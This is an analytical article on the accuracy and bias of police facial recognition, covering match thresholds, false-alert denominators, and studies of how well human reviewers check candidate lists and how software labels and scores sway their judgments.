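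Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He asked whether the technology becomes useful only when its users accept racial and gender bias, and pointed out that wrong matches also waste police time. After the Home Office published the test in December 2025, the association of elected police and crime commissioners criticised the use of the tool without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025). The data protection regulator had heard of the bias only the week before, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (ICO, 2025).

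The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't settle the argument, because the figures don't separate true matches from false ones. At the Home Office's figure of 25,000 searches a month, the fall would mean 3,500 searches with a candidate instead of 14,000. On the laboratory's clear pictures, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the true matches. If police pictures were as good, nearly all the lost leads would have been false matches. But the inspectorate found that the higher threshold removed both true and false matches. It probably removed many true ones, because police pictures are worse than the laboratory's and blur lowers the scores of true matches.

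Police could get a better answer by repeating, at both thresholds, searches from old cases in which other evidence later confirmed the suspect's identity. That would show how many real leads the stricter threshold loses on the pictures police actually have. Searches for people known to be absent from the database would show how many false leads it avoids.

A rule requiring people to check matches is also not enough evidence that they will catch the errors. HMICFRS's summary of its findings, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, says that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025. POST, however, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.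 The inspectors could not establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, highlights their finding that forces were not recording how they used the tool. Because of these gaps in the records, the absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that none occurred.

The threshold police now use is not public either, and the Home Office and the council refused to disclose it to Wilding and Boffey. According to the Home Office's summary, the algorithm at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, it did that well only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the summary refers to the same test, police were using a threshold at which at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database returned somebody else.

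### What the replacement changes

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national service. On the same test pictures, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3052 to 3981 on the algorithm's scale, because every true match scored above that range and every stranger below it. The old software's scores overlapped, so police had to choose between missed suspects and false candidates. With the new algorithm, they can avoid both when the pictures are clear and the database is this size.

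Differences between groups reappeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. At a setting loose enough to give false positives in 5% of searches, only age made a statistically significant difference, with a rate of 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. At a setting strict enough to miss 5% of true matches, the system found 95.3% of Black men and 90.2% of Black women. The old software at its strictest setting had missed Black men more often than Black women, so a force cannot assume that one product's bias will carry over to the next.

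The wide error-free range makes it easier to choose a good threshold, but it was measured on the same large, sharp pictures. A true match from dim shop-camera footage may score well below 3981. If searches with such footage return too many empty lists, police forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they had in 2024. The Home Office says the test results will inform the operational settings, which leaves the choice of threshold open.

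The Home Office had planned to begin operational tests of the new algorithm in early 2026, but police were still using the old one that November, according to Big Brother Watch. In August, Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* still described the replacement as a plan. The inspectorate has since recommended that the national system be in place by December 2027.

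### Live cameras and the choice of denominator

Live face recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, a small database of people the police are looking for, and alerts nearby officers when a score passes the threshold. The threshold needs to be very strict because the system makes so many comparisons. If it compares 3.3 million people with a watchlist of 10,000, it makes 33 billion comparisons, and a false match rate of one in a million would produce 33,000 false alerts.

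Some British live systems use a threshold of 0.6, according to POST. London's Metropolitan Police say they have used 0.64 since July 2024 and have never gone below 0.6, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police also use 0.64 and allow a lower setting only with a written rationale. Computer Weekly reports that the MP Chris Philp defended the technology by citing the laboratory's finding that results at 0.6 were equitable across gender and ethnicity. These thresholds are for software from the Japanese company NEC, so 0.64 is not necessarily laxer than the 0.80 in the Cognitec test. Essex Police, who use another supplier's software, have used a threshold of 55.

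No law sets the match threshold for British police forces. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, is that a force should keep false alerts "to an acceptable level" (quoted in Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become ‘commonplace’ as police use soars*). A Home Office minister's answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026), confirms that the department has not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications.

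The error rate a police force publishes depends heavily on whether it divides wrong alerts by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts, of which ten were wrong. POST reports a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is those ten alerts divided by some 3.3 million faces. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives about 0.5%, or one alert in 208, which is still a good result but about 1,600 times the published rate.

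Dividing false alerts by the number of faces scanned estimates a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged. It is a poor guide to whether an alert is right, because almost nobody who passes is on the watchlist and almost nobody sets off an alert. A force that stopped only ten people, chosen at random from 3.3 million passers-by, would also have a false positive rate of 0.0003%, even though every stop would be a mistake. An officer deciding whether to stop someone and the person stopped both need to know how often alerts are wrong.

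The gap is wider in Western Australia, where police reportedly had eight wrong alerts, or 0.0009% of the faces scanned and about 4% of the 209 alerts. About one alert in 26 was therefore wrong, compared with about one in 200 on the London figures. Some published figures do not allow this comparison. Essex Police reported one false match in 383,000 scans, but without the number of alerts, readers cannot tell how reliable an alert was.

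Small totals also limit what we can conclude about bias. In *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), Big Brother Watch objects that 80% of the people the London system wrongly flagged were Black. Out of ten errors, that would be eight people. This is a reason to investigate, but measuring the error rate for Black passers-by would require knowing how many of them the cameras scanned. Even then, ten errors would give only a rough estimate.

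Neither denominator shows how many wanted people walk past without an alert. Police on the street cannot count them, because they don't know who has gone by. A force could raise its threshold and report fewer false alerts by both measures without ever learning how many more wanted people it had missed. Only a trial that sends people from a test watchlist past the cameras can measure the number missed.

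### Searches that always return a list

Some searches of stored photographs use no threshold and return the top 10, 50 or 200 records however low they score, so their FPIR is 100% by design.

Police have a reason to search without a threshold, because a poor picture can give the right record a score that is low but still higher than almost everyone else's, and a threshold would discard it. For a detective with one blurred still of a murderer, 50 faces to check against phone records and alibis may be better than an empty list. With clear pictures the benefit largely disappears. In the laboratory's searches without a threshold, the right record came first or second whenever the software could process the picture, so the person sought was never among the other 198 candidates.

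Removing the threshold also evens out the differences between groups, but in an unhelpful way, because every search for an absent person then puts a stranger at the top, whatever group that person belongs to. When the laboratory searched for equal numbers of people from each of the six groups without a threshold, each group supplied between 13% and 20% of the false top candidates. With a threshold of 0.70, Black women supplied 37% and White men 4%.

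The right length for a candidate list depends on who will review it and where. The National Physical Laboratory assumed up to 200 candidates for searches after an incident, and up to six when an officer photographs someone in the street and searches from a phone. In both settings, a search with no threshold returns a full list even when the person is not in the database. If 1,000 people are searched for and 100 are in the database, the reviewer receives 1,000 full lists, and for 900 of them the correct answer is to reject every face.

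## How accurately people check the candidates a system returns

To reject a full candidate list, a reviewer has to decide that 10, 50 or 200 people who resemble the person in the picture are all somebody else. Reviewers rarely know anyone on their lists. People recognise friends and relatives without effort, even in bad photographs, but are much worse at matching strangers. Researchers have measured how much worse by showing volunteers and professionals the photographs without any score or verdict from the software.

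### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

People who know a woman well have seen her face at different ages, with different expressions and in different light, and have learned which changes to ignore. A reviewer with two photographs of a stranger can't tell whether a wider jaw comes from the lens, a gain in weight or a different person. *Understanding face matching* (2022) places familiar and unfamiliar faces on a continuum, and notes that psychologists know a good deal about what makes strangers harder to match but have no established theory of how people do it. Merino and colleagues cite research finding that, with unfamiliar faces, people rely more on the hair, ears and outline of the head than on the eyes, nose and mouth. Hair is an unreliable cue because it can change between photographs and two strangers can have the same haircut.

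Accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which Merino and colleagues use as a best case, 300 untrained people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person and were right 89.9% of the time. The faces were well lit and turned to the camera, and both pictures of a person were taken in the same session. The Kent Face Matching Test pairs a passport-style photograph with a student card picture, taken about nine months apart. On this test, 60 untrained people were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

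Accuracy also varies widely around the average. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) puts the usual error rate at 10–30%, but some people are almost always right and others do barely better than chance. People whose jobs involve checking faces are not always good at it. *Face masks and fake masks* (2024) lists checkout assistants, passport officers and police officers among the groups that have done poorly.

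### Eight faces from a passport system

Checking the lists that search software produces is harder than comparing pairs of photographs. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, ran the first published test on lists from a working system. Australia's passport office searches its records for each applicant's face to catch people who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers took real application photographs and used commercial software from Cognitec to pick the eight most similar faces from over a million passport holders. The version they used was much older than the one British police use. On half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked stranger with the applicant's own earlier passport photo. Participants had to find the applicant or say that the applicant was not there.

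In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The second experiment included people who checked such lists as part of their job, and all participants had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review lists | 24 | 48.1% |
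| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers were no more accurate than people with no experience, although they checked about 60 lists a day and had an average of eight years' service. Length of service was not measurably related to accuracy among either the officers or the examiners. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

A participant who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the officers, without ever catching a fraud, so the types of error are more informative than the total scores. When the applicant was on the list, examiners found the right face about 18 percentage points more often than the other groups and chose a wrong face about 20 points less often. When the applicant was absent, their error rate was about 25 points lower. But they were as likely as the other groups to say "not there" when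 the applicant was on the list. Their advantage was almost entirely in avoiding wrong picks, which protects innocent people on the list.

Ageing explains some of the difficulty, since the two pictures of an adult applicant were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But it can't explain the errors on lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the software, which had searched a huge database for lookalikes. In an older experiment they describe, people made errors on 30% of trials when they compared a face with ten others that researchers had chosen from a much smaller set.

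In a US government test on mugshots, the software put the right record in its top eight about 90% of the time. White and colleagues suggest halving such figures to estimate how well the system and its reviewers perform together, which would give about 45%. This estimate is rough because the reviewers' accuracy of about 50% combines results from lists that contain the applicant and lists that don't.

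### Longer lists

Police lists are often much longer than eight candidates, like the 243-name lists in the Detroit case. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's police system always returns 50 faces from more than 10 million images and never declares a match.

Suppose a reviewer has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting any one stranger. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of accepting at least one stranger would be about 10% for a list of 10 faces, 40% for 50 and 63% for 100. The actual chance should rise more slowly, because candidates further down the list look less like the person in the picture.

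*Humans and algorithms for facial recognition* (Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson, 2018) tested how the length of a candidate list affects inexperienced and experienced reviewers. According to a summary in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), the experienced reviewers were Australian government face examiners, and they judged lists of 10, 50 and 100 candidates. With lists of 100, both groups accepted more strangers as matches, found the right person less often, took longer and felt less sure of their answers.

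Response times suggest why people do worse with longer lists. People who answered correctly tended to do so quickly. Those whose first search of the list failed seem to have resorted to something closer to guessing, and a list of 100 gives them many faces to choose from. An agency that lengthens its lists to include a low-ranked correct record therefore loses some of the benefit, because the reviewer is less likely to recognise that record when it appears.

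Showing several faces together reduces accuracy in some studies but not in others. Naser and colleagues describe two studies by the same researchers that compared arrays of ten faces with single pairs. In one, people were right on 82% of arrays and 79% of pairs. In the other, they were right on 66% of arrays and 84% of pairs. Accuracy depends on both the length of the list and how closely the strangers on it resemble the target.

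### Examiners and super-recognisers

Later work supports the finding that trained examiners do better than other people. Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that, in a test that year on difficult pairs of faces, students made errors on over 30% of pairs and the professional groups on fewer than 10%. Noyes's *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (2025) found that 61 examiners also outperformed untrained people when one of the two faces was masked.

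Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, match faces exceptionally well without training. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (2025) summarises evidence that ability with faces is strongly genetic, stable over time and resistant to training. This may be why years of checking passports had so little effect.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave the passport lists to seven super-recognisers, who judged 76% of the lists correctly. The seven examiners in the original study had scored 69%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The researchers then gave 37 super-recognisers an international proficiency test for forensic specialists, with 20 hard pairs. The score is the chance that a person gives a higher "same person" rating to a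 randomly chosen true match than to a randomly chosen pair of strangers. Examiners scored 91%, super-recognisers 88% and untrained people 76%. Laboratories that sent in a joint answer, usually from several staff, scored 97%.

Examiners and super-recognisers reached similar scores, but examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs and super-recognisers 1.1 hours. In a separate test that allowed only two seconds per pair, super-recognisers did well, while examiners did no better than students and outperformed them only when given 30 seconds. The passport experiment allowed 18 seconds for eight faces, or just over two seconds each, so it may have understated what examiners can do when they have time to compare features.

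Many of the super-recognisers' errors were confident statements that two strangers were the same person, whereas the examiners made no errors of that kind. Examiners called nearly 10% of pairs inconclusive, which super-recognisers almost never did. Although super-recognisers were faster, their occasional confident false matches may make them more dangerous for a police force to rely on than examiners, who sometimes decline to answer.

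Laboratory tests for super-recognisers only partly predict performance in police work. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, invited all of Berlin's nearly 18,000 police officers to take part, and 270 completed three laboratory tests and five more built from real police images. For the police tests, the designers picked strangers whom an algorithm had wrongly matched to the target. The 68 officers who qualified as super-recognisers on the laboratory tests did better as a group on all five police tests, by modest to large margins. But individual officers' results varied across tests, and some who had not qualified did extremely well on the police images. Ramon helped to design the police tests and advises the Berlin force, so she has an interest in how the police tests compare with the laboratory ones.

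### The false matches left by a strict threshold

All these studies used lists or pairs that somebody had made difficult. Edakoth and colleagues asked how the difficulty changes with the strictness of the system, using false matches from four current commercial algorithms. They started with good passport-style photographs of 2,087 people and removed comparisons between twins. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. These four thresholds bound three bands of scores. From each band they took the three highest-scoring pairs of strangers, the hardest in that band. They added the three lowest-scoring true matches above the strictest threshold.

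The reviewers were 801 untrained volunteers with no time limit. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, in random order, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. "Not sure" counted as "different". The reviewers did not see the software's score or decision, though in real work they usually see one of these. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports experiments in which people often failed to correct the machine's errors.

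| Band of false match rates | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

The 10% can be calculated from the d′ and c in the same row. Reviewers accepted only 67% of the true matches, so they would have turned away about a third of the genuine people in the test.

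Reviewers caught 91.5% of false matches in the loosest band and 79% in the strictest, a fall of about one seventh. The share they missed more than doubled, from 8.5% to 21%. Edakoth and colleagues write that detection rates in the strictest band "dropped by more than half", which their own figures don't support.

The fall in c reflects harder pairs rather than more lenient reviewers. When the strangers look more alike, their bell curve moves towards the one for true matches, and the midpoint from which c is measured moves half as far. If reviewers keep the same standard, c should therefore fall by half as much as d′. This matches the results, in which d′ fell by 0.57 and c by 0.28. The paper also attributes the fall in c to reviewers being less inclined to answer "different" in the strictest band, but each reviewer saw the bands mixed together and could not have known which one a pair came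 from.

A strict threshold creates a selection effect by removing the false matches between people who are only somewhat alike, which leaves the reviewer with the strangers who look most alike. Software and people judge likeness somewhat differently, but they overlap enough that the hardest cases are hard for both. Better software has a similar effect. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Clothier and colleagues in which lists from newer algorithms contained more convincing strangers, and examiners did worse with these lists whether or not the right person was on them.

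A looser threshold is not necessarily safer. We can apply the experiment's acceptance rates for each band to 10 million hypothetical comparisons between different people. Nobody tested the few pairs that score above the highest threshold, so we assume reviewers accept all of them.

| False match rate at the threshold | False matches sent for review | Accepted by reviewers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
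| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | about 890 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 120 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | about 29 | 29% |

Reviewers appear three times worse at catching false matches at the strictest setting, yet about 30 times fewer errors get past them. With these algorithms and good photographs, the stricter setting also loses few true matches, because the software rejected no more than 1% of them at any of the thresholds. The practical danger is that an agency whose reviewers catch nine errors in ten at a loose setting may count on the same rate after tightening the threshold, when each remaining false match is much more likely to get through.

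Reviewers' accuracy also varied by algorithm. In the strictest band, they accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the four algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth (calculated from the published d′ and c). Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should test how well people catch a product's errors, as well as how many errors it makes. That is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four products is weak. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, which gives a precise estimate for those pairs, but each algorithm contributed only three pairs to the strictest band. The whole experiment used 39 different pairs, of which only six were true matches.

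Several features of the test probably made the reviewers appear more accurate than they would be at work. The photographs were uniformly good, and the pool of 2,087 people was much smaller than a police or passport database, so it held fewer extreme lookalikes. Nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different", whereas at a real border gate almost every pair that reaches the officer is a true match.

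### Why people miss rare impostors

People miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which either half or a tenth of the face pairs showed different people. Participants missed 25% of the mismatches when mismatches were common and nearly 50% when they were rare. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs.

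Boredom may play a part, but a reviewer who stays alert and wants to make as few mistakes as possible will also lean towards the common answer. In the terms of signal detection theory, the best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{P(\text{different}) \times \text{cost of accepting an impostor}}{P(\text{same}) \times \text{cost of rejecting a genuine person}}\right).$$

A reviewer who gets 25% of matching pairs and 25% of impostor pairs wrong when the two are equally common has a d′ of 1.35. If only one pair in ten is an impostor and both mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives a criterion of −1.63. At that criterion, the reviewer would accept 83% of impostors but make fewer mistakes in total than before. The participants who missed nearly half the impostors were therefore less biased towards accepting pairs than minimizing total mistakes would require.

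Agencies don't usually consider the two mistakes equally bad. In this example, the reviewer should favour neither answer only if accepting an impostor is nine times as bad as delaying a genuine traveller. If one traveller in a thousand is an impostor, the ratio is 999. An instruction to be vigilant doesn't specify which ratio to use, and officers mostly see faces that match.

*You shall not pass* (2020) found that participants made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer, matches or mismatches. In searches, the rarer kind is often a true match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 passport applications is fraudulent, so an officer who checks 60 lists a day might see one real duplicate every week or two. That officer will learn to expect no match and may miss the duplicate when it appears. Half the lists in their experiment contained the applicant, and they expect detection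 to be substantially worse in real work. In a police search, the same habit would protect strangers on the list from being misidentified, but some wanted people would be missed.

### Other ethnic groups and poor pictures

People generally make more errors with faces from ethnic groups other than their own. White and colleagues expected to see this in the passport experiment, but participants judged more lists correctly for non-white applicants (52.3%) than for white ones (48.1%). The researchers suggest this happened because about three quarters of Australian passport holders were white, which gave the software far more people to choose from when it looked for a white applicant's lookalikes.

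Argueta and colleagues also say that, in searches generally, what matters is the number of people in the database from the same group as the person searched for. A reviewer's difficulty with a group's faces and the number of lookalikes from that group can therefore add up or cancel out. If mostly white staff review the results from a US police database that contains many Black men, both problems could occur together. Matching reviewers to faces by race does not solve much by itself when the pairs are hard. In a test that Merino and colleagues describe, with equal numbers of Black and white faces, Black and white participants both had median scores between 56% and 64%.

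Poor pictures lower all these figures. In Merino and colleagues' experiment, people got 66.2% of difficult pairs right when the poorer picture had 30 pixels between the eyes and 63.5% at 20 pixels, about what the shop camera in the earlier example would record. At 15 pixels they were right 58.3% of the time, and at 10 they were guessing. Given the same pairs, the software was still right 95% of the time at 10 pixels. It failed only at 5 pixels, where it did even worse than people. Between the resolution at which people start guessing and the one at which the software fails, the software can still find a match that the reviewer has almost no ability to check. The faces in these pictures looked straight at the camera in even light, so the software could fail at higher resolutions on real footage.

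## How seeing the machine's answer changes a reviewer's judgment

In most of the experiments described so far, participants did not see the software's answer. Reviewers at work may see it as the word "match", a score or a place on a ranked list, sometimes with personal details beside the face. To measure how much these cues change people's judgments, researchers have attached wrong or random ones to faces and fingerprints.

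### "Same" and "different" labels

Operators who supervise airport passport gates see on a screen whether the software has accepted each traveller. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this with 210 pairs of photographs, of which only 15 showed two different people. A label beside each pair read "same" (green), "different" (red) or "unresolved" (yellow). The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for 20%. The researchers told 30 students to ignore the labels. They told another 30 that most labels were right but some were wrong, so they should check every pair carefully.

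| Instruction | Pair shows | Correct with right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | One person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Two people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check every pair | One person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check every pair | Two people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The first group could not fully ignore the labels. The labels influenced the second group more, and the worst result was for the error a border agency most wants to catch. When two different people appeared under a green "same" label, students noticed the mismatch only 48% of the time, compared with 69% when they were given no answer.

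In a third experiment, the researchers tried to build trust in the labels. Another 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first two of three blocks, and in the first block they learned after each pair whether they had been right. When wrong labels appeared in the last block, accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a right one for matching pairs, and 39 points lower for mismatches. The 39-point figure is shaky because each student saw only one wrongly labelled mismatch in that block. The feedback had also taught the students that nearly every pair matched. Even when the label was "unresolved", they accepted 60% of mismatches, compared with 31% and 37% in the other two experiments. So some of their readiness to accept impostors came from what they had learned about the pairs rather than from trust in the labels.

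In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin ran a larger test with 376 volunteers but excluded 33 for misjudging pairs of celebrity faces. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no labels. Among the other volunteers, half saw a given pair labelled "same" and half saw it labelled "different", so the labels contained no information about whether the faces matched.

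| Label | Matching pairs accepted | Mismatches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The effect was smaller than among the students, who had been told that most labels were right. Ratings on the seven-point scale differed by an average of 0.39 points between the two labels. The "full step" in the paper's abstract applies only to the middle of the scale.

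Overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 75% whatever the label, so an agency that tracked only its reviewers' total accuracy would not notice the label's effect. But when software wrongly matches two people, the reviewer always sees that pair labeled "same". The relevant error rate for catching false matches is therefore the 25% of mismatched pairs that volunteers accepted under that label, not the 19% they accepted without one.

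### Poorer discrimination or a lower standard

Fysh and Bindemann suggest that students who trusted the labels may have attended to them instead of the faces, which should have lowered their d′. Howard and colleagues looked for such a drop among their own volunteers and found no clear sign of one. The margins of error around their three d′ values overlap, but those around the criteria for the two labels do not. Howard and colleagues conclude that volunteers examined the faces just as well as before, but needed less resemblance to answer "same" under a "same" label and more under a "different" one.

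The students' results also fit a criterion shift when the pairs are grouped by the label shown rather than by whether it was correct. Under a "same" label, the students who were checking every pair accepted 85% of matching pairs and 52% of mismatches (d′ = 0.99, c = −0.54). Under a "different" label, they accepted 66% and 30% (d′ = 0.94, c = 0.06). They could tell the pairs apart about equally well under both labels, but their standard for saying "same" was 0.6 lower under the "same" label. Their d′ was slightly higher, at 1.14, when the label was "unresolved", so they may have paid less attention when they were given an answer. The students who were ignoring the labels showed no such loss, with a d′ of 1.16 and 1.08 under the two labels and 1.04 without an answer. These values are approximate because they come from group averages.

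Howard and colleagues' data cannot exclude occasional inattention either. Suppose the volunteers judged 93% of pairs exactly as the group without labels did, and copied the label on the other 7% without looking. Under a "same" label they would accept

$$0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.70 = 72\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.19 = 25\%$$

of matching pairs and mismatches, which are the figures in the table. Under a "different" label they would accept 65% and 18%, within a point of the real results. This much copying would lower d′ by only about 0.1, too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The evidence rules out a large loss of discrimination and points to the criterion as the main thing that moves, but a reviewer who now and then just agrees would leave almost the same trace.

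Tests that hide the machine's answer probably overstate how many false matches reviewers catch at work. Reviewers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches from the strictest band. They would accept about 25% if a "match" label shifted their criterion as much as it shifted the volunteers', and about 37% if the shift were as large as it was for the students who checked every pair. These projections are rough because the people and pictures were different.

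### A bare verdict or a score

Made-up labels may affect reviewers more or less than the answers of real software, which tends to be wrong about particular kinds of faces. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, used a real algorithm's answers to 160 pairs of men's faces, 16 of which were mismatches. People living in London judged each pair once without help and again with the algorithm's answer. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups learned in advance that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. It made no mistakes on the 160 pairs in the study.

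The algorithm's answers improved d′ by about the same amount in both groups, but the people who saw only verdicts leaned further towards "same". They did so even in their first judgment of each pair, before the algorithm's answer appeared, and most of the shift happened within the first 40 pairs. Nine in ten verdicts were "match", and people seem to have come to expect a match in the next pair. Those who saw scores could tell that some matches had only just passed the threshold, which may have kept them more cautious.

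The scores also affected people's confidence. People who saw scores gained the most confidence on matching pairs that scored far above the threshold, and their confidence changed less on pairs close to it. For people who saw verdicts, confidence changed by about the same amount on every pair, so they became too sure of the pairs that were hardest for the algorithm.

The bare verdicts may not have caused reviewers' bias towards "same", because a third group of 111 people, who judged the same pairs with no computer answers, showed about as much bias as the group with verdicts. People may develop this bias whenever almost every pair matches, and seeing scores may have reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because Mueller and colleagues recruited the groups one after another instead of assigning people at random, and the third group had already rated every pair for similarity. Since the algorithm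 was always right, the experiment also can't show whether seeing a score would help a reviewer catch a false match.

### A candidate's place on the list

The best evidence on ranking comes from fingerprint examiners who thought they were doing ordinary casework. For *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) slipped test cases into the work of 23 qualified examiners. Each case paired a low- or medium-quality crime-scene print with a list of 10 or 20 candidates from a search of about 3,000 records. Most lists did not contain the right print. In the others, the researchers placed it first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, and they made 55,200 comparisons in total. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues later published the research in a journal as *Impact of Human-Technology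 Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012).

The examiners spent longer on the right print when it was first on the list than when it was further down. They failed to identify it 26.2% of the time when it was first, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% when it was last, differences small enough to be due to chance. Examiners who compared the prints quickly were more likely to miss the right one if it was below first place, but its position made little difference for those who took longer. Later papers often cite the report as evidence that examiners miss matches lower down a list, which it supports only for quick comparisons.

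Examiners made 49 false identifications, or 0.09% of all comparisons, and these clustered in the first two places on the candidate list. In 37 of them, the examiner had identified more than one candidate on the same list, which the researchers thought might be a slip with the mouse. The other 12 also clustered near the top.

Similarity might explain some of the clustering more simply. The top wrong candidate on a list is usually also the one most like the crime-scene print, so examiners could have picked it for its ridges instead of its rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made such errors even when the right print was lower on the same list. But an examiner who missed the right print could still be fooled by the closest wrong one. All four errors of this kind on lists of 20 were also possible mouse slips.

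A second experiment better separated the effect of rank from that of resemblance, because the researchers shuffled some of the lists so that a print's position and score were unrelated to its ridges. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, although the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists. Examiners also missed more matching prints on the shuffled lists. Ranking probably draws some false identifications to the top, but there were too few false identifications to show how much ranking adds to the risk.

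Changing the range of the scores had no clear overall effect on how often examiners missed the right print, but in a third experiment they spent more time on candidates with higher scores. Rank and score may therefore affect how closely examiners study a candidate more than what they conclude, though studying a candidate less closely makes a miss more likely. People also don't always choose a candidate near the top of the list. The analyst in the Williams case picked the ninth.

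### Scores and criminal records beside the face

Stewart and Kukucka, in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of two kinds of information on 149 members of the American public. In one task, participants compared a surveillance picture of an armed robber with three candidates labelled with "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they compared a different robber with three men, described as having committed similar crimes, having been in prison at the time of the robbery, and having served in the Coast Guard, respectively. The researchers assigned the scores and life stories at random. Neither task included the actual robber among the candidates, so any choice of candidate was wrong.

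| Cue | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The paper's discussion says that both automation bias and contextual bias made it harder for people to identify the robbers, but this overstates the evidence for automation bias. The scores changed how alike the faces seemed, yet the 110 people who chose a candidate split almost evenly (38, 35 and 37). A group this small could hide a modest effect, but the experiment provides no evidence that a high score led anyone to accuse the wrong man.

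The higher ratings are also hard to interpret. The candidate with a score of 98 always came first on the page, which may have helped raise his ratings. Participants rated each face beside a number they had been told measured similarity, so some may have partly repeated the number instead of seeing a closer likeness. Of the 149 participants, 128 made at least two errors on a six-item attention check, which the researchers say probably weakened the effects they were looking for.

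The criminal record had the opposite pattern. It raised similarity ratings only slightly, and the overall difference between the three ratings fell just short of statistical significance. But the record doubled a candidate's chance of being chosen. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 picked the man with similar past crimes and 22 picked the man who had been in prison when the robbery took place. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some people noticed the word "incarcerated" without realizing that it gave him an alibi.

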